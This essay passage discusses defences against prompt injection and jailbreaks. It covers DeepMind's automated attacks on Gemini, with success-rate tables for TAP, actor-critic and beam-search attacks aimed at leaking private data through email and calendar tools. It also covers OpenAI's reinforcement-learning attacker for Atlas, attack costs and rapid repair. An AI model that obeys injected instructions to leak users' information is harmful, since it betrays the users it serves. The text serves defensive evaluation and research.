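Developers can also search for attacks before outsiders do. Google DeepMind built automated attackers for Gemini and added the successful attacks to its training data, as Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*. The attackers tried to make the model leak private information through a tool, such as email. The training data paired each successful injection with a response that ignored it and carried out the user's task.

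Gemini 2.5's training included the email tool but left out the calendar tool. The table gives attack success rates for Gemini 2.5 and for Gemini 2.0, which lacked this training. The TAP and actor-critic attacks write readable text, while beam search produces strings of random-looking tokens.

| Tool and attack | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Email, TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email, actor-critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
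| Email, beam search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar, TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar, actor-critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar, beam search | 98.6% | 0% |

The average rate fell by 47 percentage points for both tools, so on average the protection seems to have carried over fully from email to the calendar. But an attacker can choose the method that works best, and for TAP the rate fell by 46 points on email and by only 5 on the calendar. All three methods had supplied training attacks, so this comparison tests a new tool but not a new kind of attack. Gemini 2.5 also differs from 2.0 in many other ways, and Shi and colleagues suspect that its greater ability made it harder to protect against readable injections.

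Shi and colleagues first tried 1,799 old injections on Gemini 2.5, using five tools absent from its training. The attack success rate was 18%, down from 92% on Gemini 2.0. The researchers say this result alone would have led them to overestimate the model's robustness.

Adaptive attacks, which are tuned to a particular defence, can do worse than untuned ones. In 24 comparisons covering eight other defences, they did at least as well in 16. They did worse in the other eight, perhaps because the defended model gave the search program poor feedback. A good evaluation should therefore include both adaptive attacks and attacks carried over from other models.

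The training caused no noticeable loss of general ability, but Gemini 2.5 needed further protection. Adding a written warning against exposing private information reduced TAP's success on the calendar from 94.6% to 6.2%. With the warning alone, TAP's success against Gemini 2.0 was 10.8%, so most of the protection in this case came from the warning. The warning also has a drawback, since users sometimes want an assistant to share private information with someone they trust.

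OpenAI runs a similar loop for the agent in its Atlas browser. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an automated attacker trained by reinforcement learning that can read the agent's private reasoning, which outsiders can't see. The attacker found a new class of attack, and OpenAI trained the agent against it and sent the update to all users. The paper doesn't report rates of attack success or false refusal, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

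### Whether raising the cost is enough

OpenAI compares prompt injection to online scams and doubts that anyone will ever fully solve it. It aims to keep making attacks more difficult and expensive. On this view, augmentation is useful even if it doesn't stop every future jailbreak, as long as it removes the easy attacks and leaves few enough others for the developer to fix quickly.

The money and time an attack takes matter because many attackers give up. Creating a highly successful injection against the undefended Gemini 2.0 cost less than $10, whereas the only high-risk vulnerability in Cunningham and colleagues' final system took 30 hours to find. Those figures concern different attacks and goals, but a casual user who might spend $10 is much less likely to spend 30 hours.

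Once someone publishes a universal jailbreak, however, others can copy it with almost no effort, so the effort needed to find it no longer protects anyone. Repair speed then matters more. If people use a jailbreak 1,000 times a day, fixing it in 2 days instead of 20 prevents 18,000 uses. The faster fix still comes too late if the first use is enough to cause a disaster.

Peng and colleagues acknowledge that relying only on rapid response may be inadequate when a single harmful answer can directly cause serious damage. Rapid response works better when each failure does little harm or when an attacker needs a long series of answers, because the developer has time to notice and respond.

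Sharma and colleagues argue that the most dangerous projects often need many answers. In their illustrative model, an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If ten steps are independent, the chance of getting all the answers is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. But the steps aren't independent if one universal jailbreak works on all of them, and an attacker can retry the ones that fail. The calculation supports focusing on universal jailbreaks, but it can't show that a system is safe from them.

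Some successful jailbreaks also matter much more than others. Anthropic's draft severity scale for cybersecurity grades a jailbreak by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, and how easily people can find and use it. A jailbreak that adds no ability gets the lowest grade. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic used similar reasoning to dispute a reported jailbreak of Fable 5, saying the model's outputs contained only general information that was already public. The distinction is sensible, but a company has an interest in judging attacks on its own product to be minor.

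The argument that defenses are useful because they make attacks harder is strongest for everyday misuse and for injections whose damage people can limit or reverse. For example, an agent that asks for confirmation before sending money gives the user a chance to block a transfer that an injection caused the model to attempt. The argument is much weaker for weapons, where a few determined people may have time, money and automated tools. In those cases, the effort skilled attackers needed to get through is more informative than a 95% block rate on held-out jailbreaks, and even if a long search finds no successful attack, a better search might find one.

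Repair also requires control over the model. A company can update a classifier on its own servers within days, but it can't retrain copies of an open model that people have already downloaded. Any protection those copies have against later jailbreaks has to come from training before release. Users can also remove an external classifier or fine-tune the model again.
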